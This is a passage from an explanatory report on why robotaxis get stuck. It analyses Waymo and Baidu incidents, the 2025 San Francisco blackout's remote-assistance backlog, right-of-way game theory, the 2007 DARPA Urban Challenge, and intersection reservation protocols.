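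If the first car had stayed in its lane, however, no other Waymo was blocking the oncoming one. The oncoming car may have stopped because the gap beside the van was too narrow, or because its planner predicted that the waiting car would pull out. In the second case, two cars could deadlock with an empty lane between them, as in the simulations by Cheng and colleagues. This incident is therefore the best candidate for miscoordination within one fleet, but a bystander's clip is not enough to confirm it.

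### Empty cars in Atlanta's cul-de-sacs, May 2026

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive in north-west Atlanta complained that empty Waymos kept driving into their cul-de-sac and out again. WSB-TV reported that the cars had first appeared about two months earlier and had begun arriving in large groups in the previous couple of weeks. One neighbour counted 50 between six and seven in the morning. Another thought that almost every small cul-de-sac in the area had the same problem.

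The neighbours gave WSB-TV videos of the cars, but the count of 50 comes from one resident, who may have counted some cars more than once because they were circling. When the station's reporter visited in mid-morning, he saw one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat.

Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". In its statement in Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026), Waymo said it had worked with its "fleet partner" to do so. This suggests that part of the problem was where the fleet's operators sent empty cars, not how the cars drove once they got there. Waymo offers its Atlanta rides through Uber, but it did not name the partner in the statement.

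The circling was a routing fault, not a deadlock, because no car was waiting for another. A single Waymo can circle with no other cars involved. Fortune (2025) interviewed Mike Johns, a passenger whose Waymo kept circling a parking lot. A support agent told him the car might have a "routing issue".

A choice that is harmless for one car can become a nuisance when every car in a fleet makes it. One empty car turning around in a cul-de-sac would bother nobody, but if the same software or dispatch rule selects that street for every empty car nearby, dozens will go there. Picking at random among suitable streets would spread the cars out, just as random draws separate two robots at a doorway.

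On 16 April 2024, six Waymos blocked the way to a freeway on-ramp at Potrero Avenue in San Francisco. Waymo said that a road was closed and that the only way around was by freeway (The Washington Times, 2024). Its cars were not allowed to use San Francisco's freeways without a human driver at the time, so each car would have had the same problem if it had arrived alone. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking other drivers. A roadside team cleared them within 30 minutes.

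The Atlanta case also included an actual jam, after a resident put a child-shaped plastic warning figure with a flag in the street. The figure kept the Waymos out of the cul-de-sac, and the neighbour said that at one point eight of them were stuck "trying to figure out how to turn around".

Eight cars in single file can normally leave a blocked street one at a time, starting with the last, which has open road behind it. This fails if new cars arrive faster than the old ones leave. The neighbour counted one car every 72 seconds on another morning, and at that rate the next Waymo might well have arrived before the last one had finished turning. The cars could also get stuck if several began to turn at once and each moved into the space that another needed, forming a closed chain that taking turns would have avoided. The neighbour's description fits either explanation, but it would also fit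 if the cars were just slow.

### Long queues in 2026

The queue of 23 Waymos behind the double-parked truck on Brannan Street in November 2026 is known only from one driver's video. The cars were not deadlocked, but it is unclear why they did not go around the truck. Herger attributes the queue to the double solid line beside it. Yet almost a year earlier, Ludwick had told Bindley that a human driver would cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, and that Waymos would now do so too.

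Both accounts may be right, because a car might cross the line only if it has a clear view and a long enough gap in oncoming traffic, and a busy street may offer neither. If the double line stopped the cars, the behaviour Ludwick described was not reliable in November 2026.

Shared software can make such a queue much longer than it would be with human drivers. If each of 23 human drivers independently had a 20 per cent chance of deciding to pull out and pass the truck, the chance that none did so would be 0.8²³, or about 0.6 per cent. But when the cars run identical software and it keeps the first car from passing, it will probably keep the cars behind from passing for the same reason.

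The other case rests on one woman's TikTok video, posted on 20 May 2026. According to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, she was stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light for 50 minutes, sat through ten green lights and finally called 911.

Those numbers don't fit together well. Ten green lights in 50 minutes would mean one every five minutes, but most traffic lights complete a cycle in two minutes or less. She may have started counting late, or the wait may have felt longer than it was. The 91-second recording is too short to confirm either figure. Nothing in the account indicates that the two cars were waiting for each other, either. If one stood behind the other, the front car was blocking the rear one, and the reason the front car stayed is unknown. If they stood side by side, both may have stopped for the same reason, such as a lost connection.

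Other queues had simpler causes. A few days after the dead-end incident, KTVU found several Waymos holding up traffic in both directions in the South of Market district because one of them had trouble entering a garage. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck among the crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some cars stood idle for so long that tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion, and the closure of the Golden Gate Bridge had added to the traffic. "Gridlock" in the headline has its everyday meaning, since nothing in the report suggests a closed loop of queues.

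### Which cases count as miscoordination

None of these incidents is a proven case of miscoordination. The table applies the three questions to each of them.

| Incident | Did the cars wait on or react to one another? | Was the chain closed? | Could other choices have got them through? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot honking, 2024 | Yes, by honking | No sign of it | The cars seem to have parked anyway | Side effect of parking |
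| Four cars around a van, 2024 | Probably | Possibly | Yes, if one pulled out too early | Best candidate for miscoordination |
| Dead end, 2025 | The third waited for the other two | Probably not | Perhaps, before the contact | Cannot be told |
| Circling in Atlanta, 2026 | No | No | Yes, with other routes | Routing fault |
| Eight cars behind a sign, 2026 | Probably | Cannot be told | Probably, by leaving one at a time | Cannot be told |
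| Queue on Brannan Street, 2026 | Each waited for the one ahead | No | Only if passing the truck was safe | Obstacle, perhaps with too much caution |
| Two cars at a light, 2026 | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |

Waymo could resolve most of the uncertain cases from its own records. For the dead end, each car's speed and planned path in the ten seconds before they touched would be enough. For the four cars around the van, knowing why each of the two leading cars stopped would show whether they were waiting for each other.

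Public crash data cannot be used to count standoffs between robotaxis, because a standoff in which the cars never touch is not a crash. Waymo reported more than 1,400 crashes to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and 17 November 2025, but Zhou points out that the data do not distinguish crashes with human drivers from crashes with other autonomous vehicles, so they cannot be used to count how often two Waymos have hit each other either.

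## When stuck robotaxis all wait for the same human helpers

A robotaxi that cannot determine how to proceed usually stops and requests human help. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, office staff respond to the car's request with an answer or a suggestion, and the car then drives on by itself. By telling one car to go first, a helper can end a standoff that two cars would never resolve on their own. But a fleet shares a small number of helpers, so cars on opposite sides of a city can delay one another.

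### Waiting for an answer in a traffic lane

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, so the average car can use at most 1.4 minutes of help per hour before the agents fall behind. The real limit is lower because the 70 include an emergency team that also deals with collisions, police and towing (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

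Unlike a caller on hold to a call centre, a robotaxi waiting for an agent may be blocking a traffic lane. Because it holds the lane while it waits, it meets the hold-and-wait condition for deadlock. If it pulled over before asking for help, it would free the lane, and a slow answer would inconvenience only its passengers.

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach a stable, stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum standard for such stops. He suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, meaning it still depends on a person to take over. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, meaning no person has to take over.

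### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

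Waymo (2026) filed the most detailed figures on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. 829 Waymos drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). This timeline combines the two accounts.

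| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights are dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation begin to far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo, which delays it by 40 minutes |
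| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time |

Suspending the service stopped new rides, but cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. Some would have had to cross more dark signals on the way.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppage events in the area during those 11 hours, an average of just under two per car. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrongly described the events as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March hearing.

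More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA counts at least 63 of these retrievals, though Waymo notes that some of the cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

The total probably overstates how often the cars couldn't handle dark signals on their own. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by erratic drivers, congestion and other stationary vehicles, and that only an expert review could show whether a car needed the help it received. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made fewer than one stop for every four signals they crossed.

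The 96 per cent figure, however, doesn't measure how long the cars stood still. A car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after fifty. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted more than 53 hours. Waymo keeps the durations confidential, and its representatives declined to give them at the March hearing.

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six reported the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. In seven, a stopped Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many cases because its staff were busy keeping services running.

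Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too. The delay was especially harmful because the dispatchers knew which cars were blocking ambulances and fire engines, and Waymo needed that information to decide which to free first.

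Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The 7,000 crossings support his view. The hotline had also failed before, though Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. On 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

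### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published its request rates, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the agents can answer 10 requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 8. If a blackout raises that to 12, the backlog grows by two a minute and reaches 60 after half an hour. A car that sends a request then will wait six minutes for an answer.

Normal variation in requests would rarely cause this. At 8 requests a minute, the agents expect 240 in half an hour and can handle 300. If cars get into difficulty independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 15, so it will exceed 300 only about once in ten thousand half-hours. The blackout brings 360 requests because it gives every car the same reason to ask for help. A company can therefore have enough staff for years of ordinary traffic but too few for a blackout.

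The backlog grows faster if waiting cars block others that then need help too. Suppose each waiting car causes one extra request every 20 minutes. With Q cars waiting, the backlog now grows by 2 + Q/20 a minute, which gives Q = 40(e^(t/20) − 1) after t minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting, no extra requests | Cars waiting, with extra requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 20 | 40 | 69 |
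| 30 | 60 | 139 |

After half an hour, a new request now takes about 14 minutes to reach an agent instead of six.

The extra requests can also keep the backlog growing after the power comes back. If the traffic lights start working again after half an hour, the original requests might fall to 8 a minute. Without extra requests, 60 cars are waiting at that point, and the agents clear them in another half-hour. With extra requests, a backlog of Q cars changes by Q/20 − 2 a minute, so it shrinks only if fewer than 40 cars are waiting. Because 139 are waiting in this case, the backlog keeps growing.

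In this example, the backlog passes 40 after 14 minutes, and from then on the jam can sustain itself. (The backlog would level off eventually, because a car already waiting doesn't add new requests.) The company then has to bring in more agents, make the cars ask for help less often or send people out to move them.

It is unclear how strong this effect was in San Francisco. Waymo lists waiting behind another stationary vehicle as one reason its cars stopped, so some cars probably got stuck because others had. But the company has not published how many did, or how many of those sent a request for help.

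### Robotaxis blocking robotaxis

Smith was struck by images from the blackout of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which he had also experienced. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, or several at once. He doubts this is easy if the company's software and remote assistance treat each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

Suppose three Waymos are lined up at an unlit traffic light and all three have requested help. Answering the second or third car is useless until the first has moved. Answering requests in the order they arrive works here, since the front car probably stopped and sent its request first. It works less well across a city, where a car alone on a quiet side street that requested help at 5:00 would get an answer before a car that requested it at 5:05 with two buses and an ambulance behind it.

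Handling requests in order of arrival also fails when cars block one another in a ring, as in the four-cell intersection described earlier. An agent who looks at one car at a time sees another car blocking it and can only tell it to wait. Four agents could each give that reasonable answer to a different car, and all four cars would stay stuck. Somebody has to look at the four cars together and find one that can back out.

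The agents can become part of a deadlock. Suppose each agent has to stay with a car until it moves, and every agent is handling a car stuck behind another Waymo. If the cars in front still need an agent, nothing can move, because the agents are waiting for the cars behind, which are waiting for the cars in front, which are waiting for an agent. Letting agents leave a car they cannot help and return to it later breaks the deadlock by removing the no-pre-emption condition. Waymo's filing does not cover how its agents handle such cases, but the high share of cars that eventually drove on suggests that lasting deadlocks of this kind were rare, if they happened at all.

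Smith suspected that poor handling of requests might have made the delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would have. He also considered that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account of a backlog best fits an overloaded queue, but it does not show how much of the delay came from having too few agents and how much from answering requests in a poor order.

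Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and request fewer confirmations. A new alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the illustrative queue, that warning would be most useful in the first 14 minutes. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had created a system to prioritise urgent problems and had given its hotline staff more training.

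These measures should help most in another blackout. An earthquake or a flood would cause different problems, which marking dark signals would not solve. Extra agents would help whatever the cause, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per car or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

The main problem during the blackout was an overload of requests to the human agents, not poor coordination among the cars. Most of the stuck cars were probably waiting, directly or behind other cars, for an agent who was busy elsewhere, and the agents were not waiting for the cars. The cars did compete for the agents' time, though. Each request was a sensible precaution for the car that made it, but together the requests delayed everyone. No car could tell how long the queue was, so only the company could make them all send fewer requests. Some groups of Waymos may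 also have blocked one another in closed chains, but the published figures don't show how many.

### When cars lose contact with the company

Many cars can also stop at once when their human helpers aren't overloaded. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had two well-known cases in San Francisco. In June 2022, a group of its cars lost contact with a company server and jammed an intersection. In August 2023, about ten stopped in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a large event that had overloaded the mobile phone network. The bottleneck in the second case was the connection to the helpers, not the number of helpers. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing traffic in the months before August 2023.

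A much larger halt happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. According to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were involved. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

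Human help was also scarce in Wuhan. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a passenger who pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system hung up, and it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. The lack of help made the stoppage worse for passengers but did not cause it. The cars stopped because of a common cause, not miscoordination, although those stopped in the lane could block cars behind them.

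The exact cause is still not public. Police attributed the halt to a system failure. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. That would explain why so many stopped at once, and one passenger recalled being told of a network fault, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

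Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day, and regulators responded to the outage by halting new robotaxi licences nationwide, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to new cities, and officials told local governments to review the safety of their programmes. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and some cities then began issuing permits again. By early August, people could book Apollo Go cars again in three outlying districts of Wuhan.

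China also approved a mandatory safety standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, due to take effect on 1 July 2027. It sets out when and how a car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Work on the standard began in 2025, so it was not simply a reaction to Wuhan. Under the most relevant provisions of the June draft, as described in 王's column *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026), a car must not rely on remote assistance to drive and must cope by itself if the connection fails, for example by stopping safely.

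Whether such a rule would prevent another incident like the one in Wuhan depends on where the cars stop. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected that Baidu's cars had carried out a "safe stop" designed without accounting for how many cars stopping at once would affect traffic. Pulling over would keep the lanes clear, but a hundred cars that lose their connection at the same moment need a hundred places to pull over, and an elevated road may have none.

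## Deciding who crosses an intersection first

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers must work out the order themselves. In the United States, the first vehicle to reach its stop line normally goes first. If two arrive at about the same time, the one on the left yields to the one on the right. A driver turning left also yields to oncoming traffic. These rules are easy to program, but they leave some cases undecided.

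### Gaps in the right-of-way rules

Suppose four cars arrive at the same moment, one from each side. The northbound car yields to the westbound car on its right, the westbound car yields to the southbound, the southbound to the eastbound, and the eastbound to the northbound. This is the same circular wait as in the four-cell example, except that the intersection is empty. With three cars the rule works, because one of them has no car on its right. If the eastbound car were missing, the southbound car would go first, then the westbound and finally the northbound.

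The rules also assume that everyone agrees on who arrived first. Suppose car A comes within three metres of its stop line at 0 seconds but doesn't stop until 3 seconds, while car B comes within three metres at 1 second and stops at 2 seconds. A was first if arriving means getting within three metres of the line, but B was first if it means stopping. If A's program uses the first definition and B's uses the second, both cars go, and if the definitions are swapped, both yield.

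Measurement errors can cause the same disagreement even between cars that share a definition. In one of the road deadlocks that *A-DRIVE* lists, cars arrive almost together, and small errors in their positions or clocks cause each one to assign itself the lower priority.

### Why fear of a collision prolongs a standoff

A simple game shows what happens when no rule decides which car crosses first. Two cars each choose to go or to yield. The table gives one car's losses in seconds.

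| | The other car goes | The other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | C (a collision) | 0 |
| This car yields | 3 | 5 |

If one car goes and the other yields, neither can do better by changing its choice, as long as a collision is worse than a 3-second delay. This is true whichever car goes first, and a right-of-way rule is useful because it settles which one does. Without a rule, two identical cars have to choose at random whether to go or yield, each with the same probabilities.

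Let p be the chance that each car goes. In equilibrium, going and yielding must have the same average loss, since otherwise a car would always pick the one with the smaller loss. The average loss is pC for going and 3p + 5(1 − p) for yielding. Setting these equal gives p = 5/(C + 2).

If each car loses 20 seconds in a collision, each goes with probability 0.23, and it takes an average of about 2.5 rounds before anyone moves. If each loses 1,000 seconds, each goes with probability 0.005, and the wait averages about 100 rounds, or more than eight minutes at five seconds a round. The average loss per car in a single round is 5C/(C + 2), where C is the loss from a collision in seconds. This is almost 5 seconds when C is large. Both cars would therefore do better under a rule that decides who goes first, because even the car that has to wait would lose only 3 seconds.

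This calculation treats every round as the last. A car that looks ahead would consider that if both yield, it will face the same choice again. If V is the expected cost at the start of a round, yielding costs 3p + (1 − p)(5 + V), and V equals pC, the expected cost of going. Setting the two costs equal gives Cp² + 2p = 5. The cars then take more risk in each round and wait for fewer rounds.

| Cost of a collision | Average rounds, one round at a time | Average rounds, looking ahead |
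|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 seconds | 100 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 seconds | 100,000 | 224 |

Looking ahead greatly shortens the standoff, but the wait still grows roughly with the square root of the penalty for a collision. The game also leaves out braking. When two real cars both start to move, they usually detect each other and stop in time, so going is less dangerous than the game assumes. Real cars can also edge forward to signal their intentions. The numbers are therefore not forecasts, but they do show how a larger collision penalty lengthens a standoff between evenly matched cars. If a car's software permits no risk, p is zero, and two such cars never move.

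### Taking advantage of a car that always yields

A driver who knows that the other car will always yield can always go first. The New York Times reported in 2015 that one of Google's cars had failed to get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. The car kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward.

Pedestrians can do the same, and a car that yields to every one of them may make no progress on a busy street. According to *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020), Fox and colleagues proposed a model called sequential chicken to address this at intersections without signals, and Camara and colleagues later fitted it to laboratory experiments in which pedestrians played the game.

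In the model, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing point along paths divided into boxes. On each turn, they simultaneously choose to advance one box or two. If both are at the crossing point together, each receives a crash penalty, again measured in seconds. Working backwards from the crossing point gives the best strategy at every earlier pair of positions. Each player is unlikely to slow down when far from the crossing point, but the probability of slowing down rises towards one half per turn as they get closer. Once one slows down and the other does not, the faster one passes first.

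A vehicle that follows this strategy always keeps some chance of not yielding, which gives pedestrians a reason to let it pass. Deliberately keeping a risk of hitting someone is hard to defend. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, suggest that a much smaller penalty may be enough, such as the discomfort of a vehicle coming too close.

In the first test of the model with a real self-driving vehicle, 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them in similar proportion. A passenger could cut the vehicle's power at any time. The pedestrian went first in 57 per cent of the contested situations and the vehicle in 43 per cent. As the model predicts, pedestrians were more likely to have yielded the closer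 they got.

The crash cost that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was only 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect people in real traffic to act as if a collision cost millions. They suggest that the pedestrians were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding a collision. The safety measures must also have mattered, because the passenger made three emergency stops and the pedestrians involved said they had deliberately tested the passenger. The vehicle used sequential chicken throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the method saves compared with always yielding.

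### The 2007 Urban Challenge

Driverless cars from different teams had already met at four-way stops in 2007. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held its Urban Challenge that November on a former air force base in Victorville, California. DARPA called it the first time autonomous vehicles had interacted with both manned and unmanned traffic in an urban environment. In the final, eleven driverless cars shared the streets with about 50 human-driven cars, and six of the eleven finished the course.

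The teams had to turn the right-of-way rules into software. Boss, the winning car from Carnegie Mellon University, used a zone around each stop line that extended three metres back along the lane. It recorded when each car's front bumper, including its own, entered a zone, and ranked the cars by arrival time. To apply the yield-to-the-right rule, it shifted the arrival times of cars on its right half a second earlier and those of cars on its left half a second later.

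Two copies of Boss on neighbouring sides of an intersection would agree on who goes first, even if they arrived close together, as long as both measured the times correctly. But if four copies arrived within half a second of one another, the adjustment would lead each to calculate that the car on its right had arrived earlier, leaving all four in a circular wait.

A team at the University of Texas at Austin used a simpler method. When its car stopped, it spent up to a second recording which other stop lines had cars at them, then waited for those cars to go. This avoided tracking individual cars through the intersection. However, if two such cars stopped within a second of each other, each could record the other as having arrived first.

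Under the event's guidelines, if a car did not take its turn, the others should wait ten seconds and then proceed cautiously. A timeout like this ends a circular wait, but identical cars whose timers start together still need a tie-break, such as a random delay.

Boss also checked that it had room to leave the intersection before entering, which helps prevent gridlock. If another vehicle still blocked its exit after 15 seconds, it looked for a different route. Stanford University's Junior, which came second, had a special state for waiting while another car went out of turn. If Junior made no progress for a long time, it could plan a path around the blockage that ignored some traffic rules.

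The race hardly tested these recovery methods, because the organisers could pause any robot by radio and often did when a jam formed. Junior spent an estimated 26 minutes paused while other robots were stuck or in difficulty, so it almost never had to use its own recovery methods.

### What the cars' logs revealed

The cars' own records are available for the Urban Challenge, whereas they are usually missing for robotaxi standoffs. In *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Oren (2007) reports watching a jam from the press area beside a four-way stop. The University of Central Florida's car froze at its stop sign. Cornell University's car, Skynet, came up behind it, pulled out to pass and froze as well. The University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben, then drove through the gap between them.

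*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same jam. Skynet had pulled out after the car ahead made no progress, as the rules allowed. Another robot then turned into the lane towards it, and the organisers paused both. After the other robot passed, Skynet could not get back into its own lane, so it pulled over and waited. The organisers paused it again when Ben arrived. Skynet was therefore stopped on the organisers' orders for part of the time, though from the roadside it seemed to have frozen on its own.

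Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions or close calls between robots during the six-hour race. Two of the close calls began with both cars yielding. In one, Talos, the car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), waited at a stop line for Virginia Tech's Odin, which was approaching from another road. Odin stopped as it entered the intersection. Talos calculated that a stationary car would never reach it, and started to cross. Odin started at almost the same time, and Talos had to brake and swerve. Later, Talos yielded to another car, Ben, which stopped. Both then entered the intersection, but Ben stopped again and let Talos finish its turn.

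Talos treated stopped cars as if they would stay stopped. This is reasonable for a parked car but not for one waiting to cross. Talos and a waiting car could therefore both yield and then both go, even if their sensors and brakes were working.

The collision between Talos and Skynet had several causes. Skynet was turning at an intersection when its software registered an obstacle that didn't exist, so it braked and reversed. Talos should have queued behind the human-driven car following Skynet, but a bug made its lane appear three metres wider than it was, and Talos drove past that car to the stop line. It then began to overtake Skynet.

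Talos predicted the movement only of objects that its sensors had tracked at more than 3 metres per second. Skynet was slower than that, so Talos treated it as a group of fixed objects and planned a path closely around it. As Talos turned back in front of Skynet, Skynet moved forward at about 1.5 metres per second. Skynet's planner had ignored Talos because it was outside the lane boundaries that Skynet was using, and tracked it as a moving object only in the last second before contact. The cars touched at low speed, and both finished the course.

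Faulty perception and the lane bug explain much of this collision, so it isn't a clear case of miscoordination. But Fletcher and colleagues also blame a failure to anticipate the other vehicle's intentions. They point out that even perfect detection would have shown only how Skynet was moving, not that it was about to start again. Some of the human drivers on the course had the same difficulty. They could not make eye contact with a robot, so they watched its front wheels to judge where it would go.

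### Reserving space and time

A computer at the intersection can remove uncertainty about who goes first by setting the order for every car. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a system in which cars reserve their crossing in advance.

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how quickly it can accelerate and brake.
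2. The computer, called an intersection manager, checks whether the car can cross safely without conflicting with earlier reservations.
3. If it can, the manager confirms the reservation and adds any restrictions the car must follow. Otherwise it rejects the request or makes a counter-offer.
4. The car may enter only with a reservation, and must cross as the reservation specifies.

The simplest policy is first come, first served, which Dresner (2008) describes in *Extended Thesis Abstract for Doctoral Mentoring Program*. It divides the intersection into a grid of tiles. If two cars want the same tile at the same time, the intersection manager gives it to the car whose request came first. The cars don't have to agree on who reached the stop line first, because only the manager's list of requests determines the order.

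Suppose the manager uses the four cells from the earlier example. Each car crosses one cell per step, and a cell must stay empty for one step between cars. Four cars arrive together, and their requests reach the manager in the order shown. The manager gives each car the earliest crossing still free.

| Car | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound | South-east, step 1 | North-east, step 2 |
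| Westbound | North-east, step 4 | North-west, step 5 |
| Southbound | North-west, step 1 | South-west, step 2 |
| Eastbound | South-west, step 4 | South-east, step 5 |

The northbound and southbound cars cross together, then the other two, and all four get through in five steps. They would need 11 steps if the manager closed the whole intersection for one car at a time, with the same gap between cars. No car enters until it has booked every cell it needs, so the hold-and-wait condition for deadlock never arises inside the intersection. Booking each cell only for the time a car will use it also avoids most of the wasted space one would expect from Coffman and colleagues' argument.

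Cars can still deadlock on the approach. If the second car in a lane books a crossing before the first, it may hold space that the first car needs. The first car then waits for that space, while the second waits for the first to move. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes a version of the protocol that limits how far back a car can be when it books. When the manager rejects a request, it uses that car's distance to set the limit, which it lifts after confirming a reservation. This prevents cars further back from repeatedly taking the space that the car in front needs.

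### What the reservation system saves and assumes

Dresner and Stone measure delay as the travel time that the intersection adds to a car's trip. In their simulations, reservations significantly outperformed traffic lights and stop signs. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes the reduction in delay compared with traffic lights as drastic when traffic is balanced and every vehicle is autonomous. The advantage should be smaller if one road carries nearly all the traffic, because a traffic light can then stay green for that road most of the time.

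First come, first served also doesn't account for how urgent each trip is. Vasirani and Ossowski extended the system so that cars bid for reservations, which favors drivers who value their time more. Dresner and Stone added priority for emergency vehicles and a way to include human drivers. Their intersection manager can imitate a traffic light, so a city could introduce the system before all cars were autonomous, though with less benefit.

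The system is designed so that a lost radio message causes delay and not a collision, because a car must wait until it receives confirmation. But *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the system also assumes every intersection has the special equipment and no vehicle suffers a catastrophic malfunction. A car that breaks down in the middle of the intersection occupies cells that the manager has reserved for other cars. If those cars are already inside when they detect the stopped car, they can block one another, just as warehouse robots can when one of them runs late.

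*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) acknowledges that the system's infrastructure is too expensive for some intersections and proposes that cars there coordinate directly. This works for low to moderate traffic and needs no roadside computer, but all the cars must still have radios and follow the same protocol. *A Look at Motion Planning for AVs at an Intersection* (Krishnan, Aadithya and colleagues, 2018) criticises many later methods because cars have to transmit large amounts of data about their current and desired states, which raises privacy concerns and can cause failures when data are lost.

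### Backing out of a deadlock

*A-DRIVE* assumes that cars will sometimes deadlock even with a good protocol. It covers cars that arrive at nearly the same time and cars that stop too far over the line and block oncoming traffic. In a variant of the second case, there is no marked line, and the waiting car leaves too little room for a large vehicle. The paper also covers single-track roads so long that two cars enter from opposite ends before either can detect the other.

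A car detects a deadlock by combining its map of other vehicles' paths with its sensors, radio messages and the time it has been waiting. It then decides who should move according to three rules:

- A car that places itself inside the shared stretch of road has priority over one that places itself outside.
- If both are inside, the one that would find it harder to back out has priority.
- If both are outside, they draw random numbers.

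A car that has overshot its stop line may still estimate that it is outside the intersection because of a positioning error. The first rule correctly makes it reverse, since it is the car in the way.

To compare how hard it is to back out, each car calculates a yielding cost:

cost = s × (distance to a passing place) + t × (number of cars behind)

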